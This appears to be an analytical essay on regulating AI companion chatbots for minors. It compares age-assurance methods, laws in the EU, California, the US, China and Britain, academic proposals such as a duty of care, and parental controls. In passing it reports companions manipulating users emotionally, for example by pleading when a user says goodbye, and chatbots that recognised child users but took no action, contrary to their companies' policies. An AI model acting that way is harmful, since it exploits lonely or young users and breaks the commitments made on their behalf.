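The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s. But its records may well list a thirteen-year-old as an adult if she gave a false date of birth when she signed up.

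## Age checks and the duties of companies and regulators

Minors can get past the simplest age check by entering a false date of birth, so a rule that protects only minors does little unless companies can tell which users are minors. Jarovsky has made no known public demands about age checks, or about AI companions specifically. Her documented demands are more general, and none is limited to minors.

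### What Jarovsky asks for

In her 2022 paper, Jarovsky makes her most detailed demand, that EU lawmakers tighten the data-protection rules on consent and fairness. Tighter rules would protect everyone whose data a company handles. They could cover AI companions that manipulate people into disclosing more, but they wouldn't settle whether a fourteen-year-old should have a companion.

In March 2026 Jarovsky called on elected authorities to make bold regulatory decisions about AI in general immediately. Her demand again covers everyone. The public summary doesn't name any decisions, so either a ban on companions for minors or a licensing scheme for AI laboratories would seem to satisfy her demand.

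Jarovsky has asked even less of companies. She came closest to a demand in October 2026, when she commented that the Texas lawsuit could become a template for governments that want AI companies to prioritise safety. She hasn't said publicly what a safe chatbot would do differently.

She also doesn't seem to have said how she weighs child protection against privacy. She lists privacy invasion among AI's problems in Newsletterly, but doesn't rank it against the others. In edition 286, from the spring of 2026, she warned that countries "undoing digital rights" might lead to a broader erosion of fundamental rights, according to Reletter's summary. But that edition was about Japan loosening its privacy law to foster AI, and someone could object to that and still accept some loss of privacy to protect children. Given her background, she would probably want any age check to collect as little data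 as possible.

### The proposals of Ciriello and Szczuka

In "Governing AI Companions", Jarovsky talks with Ciriello and Szczuka. One of the papers behind the conversation is probably *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, which Ciriello and Szczuka wrote with the legal scholar Henry Fraser. The proposals in it are theirs, not Jarovsky's.

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compare Australia's online safety code, the new laws in New York and California, and OpenAI's own policies. They think age limits and filters for harmful content are necessary but not enough, because much of the harm develops over months of private conversation. For example, a filter that checks one message at a time would presumably let a companion tell a lonely user "I'm all you need" every night for a year.

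They therefore also want rules about the relationship. OpenAI's policies go furthest, and include moving a severely distressed user to a less emotive model and alerting the parents of a child in acute distress. OpenAI admits that detecting distress reliably is the hard part, and nobody outside the company can enforce these policies.

For enforcement, Fraser and colleagues prefer the Australian code, which the industry drafted and the country's eSafety Commissioner approves and enforces. Companies must handle complaints, report every year and employ trust and safety staff, and the maximum penalty is A$49.9 million. (Ciriello has an honorary advisory affiliation with the Commissioner, which the paper discloses.)

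Their most ambitious proposal is a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in the best interests of all their users, including adults. They expect companies to object that they couldn't know in advance what they were liable for. They write that Britain began with a similar idea and ended up with fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them. Under their proposal, following such rules wouldn't be enough, but they leave the details to future work.

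The duty fits Jarovsky's view that designers are responsible for how their designs affect people. But a cautious company might read "best interests" as a reason to cut off the widower who talks to Replika, which is the kind of well-meant decision she warned against.

### Three ways to find out a user's age

Age assurance is any method of finding out a user's age. The cheapest is self-declaration, in which the user enters a date of birth or ticks a box. It collects almost no data, but it fails whenever a child lies. Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, notes that most terms of service set the minimum age at 13, so a twelve-year-old can get in by claiming to be a year older. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, says minors can get past most such limits this way. American law has largely tolerated this. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*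 describes a "massive loophole" that in effect lets services take users' word for their age.

Age estimation means guessing someone's age from a photo of their face or from how they behave and write. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, published in February 2026, tested popular chatbots in 1,050 experiments, using prompts that stated a user's age or hinted at it. The chatbots could estimate age from these prompts, but they took no action when the user was a child, which contradicted their companies' own policies. Some companies may have fixed this since then, but the study suggests that the obstacle at the time was less the technology than how companies chose to use it.

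Estimators also make mistakes. Suppose one million teenagers use a chatbot and its estimator takes 5% of them for adults. Then 50,000 teenagers get the adult service. Most of them would probably be seventeen rather than thirteen, which makes the error less alarming, but some thirteen-year-olds write like adults. If the same chatbot has ten million adult users and the estimator takes 5% of them for teenagers, 500,000 adults get the restricted service. The company could demand stronger evidence before it treats anyone as an adult, but then fewer teenagers would get the adult service and more adults would get the restricted one.

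The data used in age checks is also sensitive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports concerns about companies analysing young people's chats, biometrics or behaviour to determine their age. A company that runs an AI companion already has the chats, so it may not need to collect anything new, but it would be using young people's private messages for a purpose they didn't have in mind when they wrote them.

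Document checks are usually the hardest to fool, although a teenager can borrow an older brother's licence. Some adults have no suitable document. These checks also collect the most revealing data, typically a name, an exact date of birth and a photograph. In New America's *Tech Companies Want to Rein in Chatbots Before Congress Does* (2025), Sydney Saubestre of the Open Technology Institute says there is no commercially reasonable way to tell minors from adults without sensitive data such as government identification, and worries that repeated checks would create more chances for that data to be exposed.

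Jarovsky objects to mandating such checks "before it's privacy-protective", which leaves room for better ones. An independent service could check the document and confirm to the app only that the user is over 18. The app would not receive the user's name, but the service would.

How strict an age check should be presumably depends on what it restricts access to. It seems reasonable to ask for an identity document before sexual role-play, but doing the same for algebra help would make millions of people identify themselves to do their homework.

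OpenAI's plan combines age prediction for everyone with document checks for adults it has wrongly classified as minors. In the hypothetical, up to 500,000 adults would need to show identity documents to correct the mistake. The 50,000 teenagers wrongly classified as adults would have no reason to report it.

### What the law requires

**European Union.** The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and protects both adults and children. A separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age also requires significant harm.

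If a companion chatbot makes a woman feel guilty for going to bed, a regulator could probably show that it changed her decision, but an hour of lost sleep is hardly significant harm. Critics think this threshold is too high. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the Act clearly recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, even without physical harm. The Act's preamble already mentions psychological health and harms that accumulate over time, so a court might already read the ban as covering such damage. The larger obstacle is the requirement that harm be "significant", because a regulator would have to prove serious harm from a habit whose long-term effects are still uncertain.

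Jarovsky's privacy-based approach might avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on showing that anyone became ill.

Companions not covered by the ban have mostly had to meet basic transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that existing EU rules are not enough, particularly since OpenAI decided in January 2026 to put advertising in ChatGPT. He wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to address the incentives that advertising creates. In April he expected the Act in the second half of 2026.

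California's governor approved SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. For all users, companies must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and report on it annually. They must also tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled. For minors, they must always give this notice, repeat it every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by violations of the law can sue.

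The extra duties apply to users the company knows are minors, but the law doesn't require it to check, so a company that would rather not know has little reason to ask. Reminders are also a weak remedy for attachment because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, people can respond strongly to a chatbot while fully aware of what it is. None of these duties would stop a companion from pleading with a user who says goodbye.

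The scope of California's law is better than its remedies. It exempts chatbots "used only for" purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, while New York's similar law exempts those "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes. ChatGPT therefore seems to fall under California's law but may not be covered by New York's. This difference in wording could determine whether a fifteen-year-old who starts using ChatGPT for algebra and ends up confiding in it is protected.

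**United States.** Senator Josh Hawley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the GUARD Act, S. 3062, in October 2025. It would require a "reasonable age verification process" and certain disclosures, and would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Biometric Update's *AI chatbots face age assurance clampdown prompted by teen suicide, psychosis* reports that the bill would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or encourage suicide. The bill would close the gap in California's law, but companies would have to check adults' ages too. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

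Chinese regulators published draft rules on "anthropomorphic interactive AI" in the last days of 2025, aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's impact would depend largely on whether it covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* presents the measures as part of a shift from broad principles to detailed, operational rules.

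A ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors is easier to apply than a ban on manipulation, because an inspector can see whether an app offers virtual girlfriends to fifteen-year-olds. But it also covers a virtual grandmother who only asks about school, and it doesn't cover a virtual best friend who begs the child not to leave. China's internet companies already have to verify users' real identities, so an age limit is easier to enforce there. Users there also have less privacy to begin with.

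In the summary of edition 285, Jarovsky praised China's approach to AI ethics as "more comprehensive, structured, and pragmatic" than those of the United States and the European Union. The summary appeared months before the measures took effect and doesn't mention companions, so it isn't an endorsement of the ban.

Britain is planning something similar. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the government said in June 2026 that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play and require other AI chat apps to restrict "intimate functionalities".

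### The case for parental controls

ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, criticizes age verification and outright bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It argues that legislators are reusing flawed social media policies that cut children off from a technology's benefits instead of targeting its risks. Nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills have been introduced, and ITIF fears that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without protecting children. It prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents.

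Parents also disagree about what is good for their children. One father might be glad that his shy son practises conversation with a chatbot, while another would be appalled, and a legal age limit makes the decision for both.

Parental controls can work. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, Redeker (2026), a stay-at-home mother, describes how her daughter, then about seven, saw an advertisement for an AI friend while playing a marble game. "I can talk to it about my day when you're not around," the girl told her. The iPad needed a parent's approval for every download, so the request went to Redeker's phone and she refused it. Even so, the episode led her to take away the tablets, which she had already found too much to monitor.

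This is one family, and a seven-year-old is the easiest case. A parent who refuses an AI friend may still approve ChatGPT for homework, and won't be asked again when the child starts talking to it about loneliness. Parents may also not know what to look for. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts about AI companions in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers, and finds that the two groups' accounts differ.

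The same study notes that research on the benefits of chatbots hasn't looked specifically at adolescents or at companions, which weakens the argument about lost benefits. The evidence of harm to minors also has gaps, since the farewell experiments tested only adults. Fraser and colleagues reply to critics of bans that young people could still use chatbots that have adequate safeguards. They concede that some children would lose a companion they rely on, and want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice.

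Jarovsky does not appear to have publicly answered the case for parental controls. The best answer from her 2022 reasoning is that users can do little about a manipulative design except leave, and parents can do even less because they usually don't see the conversation. If parents could see all of it, a teenager who is afraid of her father would have one fewer place to say so. Controls also protect only the children whose parents set them up, and children whose parents pay little attention may be the most likely to want an AI friend.

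A ban on manipulative replies to any user would protect these children without age checks. It would also cover the 50,000 teenagers in the hypothetical, because the adult service would have to follow the same rule. But it wouldn't stop a fourteen-year-old from having a romance with a chatbot that never pleads or lies. To prevent that, legislators would still need an age limit and a way to enforce it.
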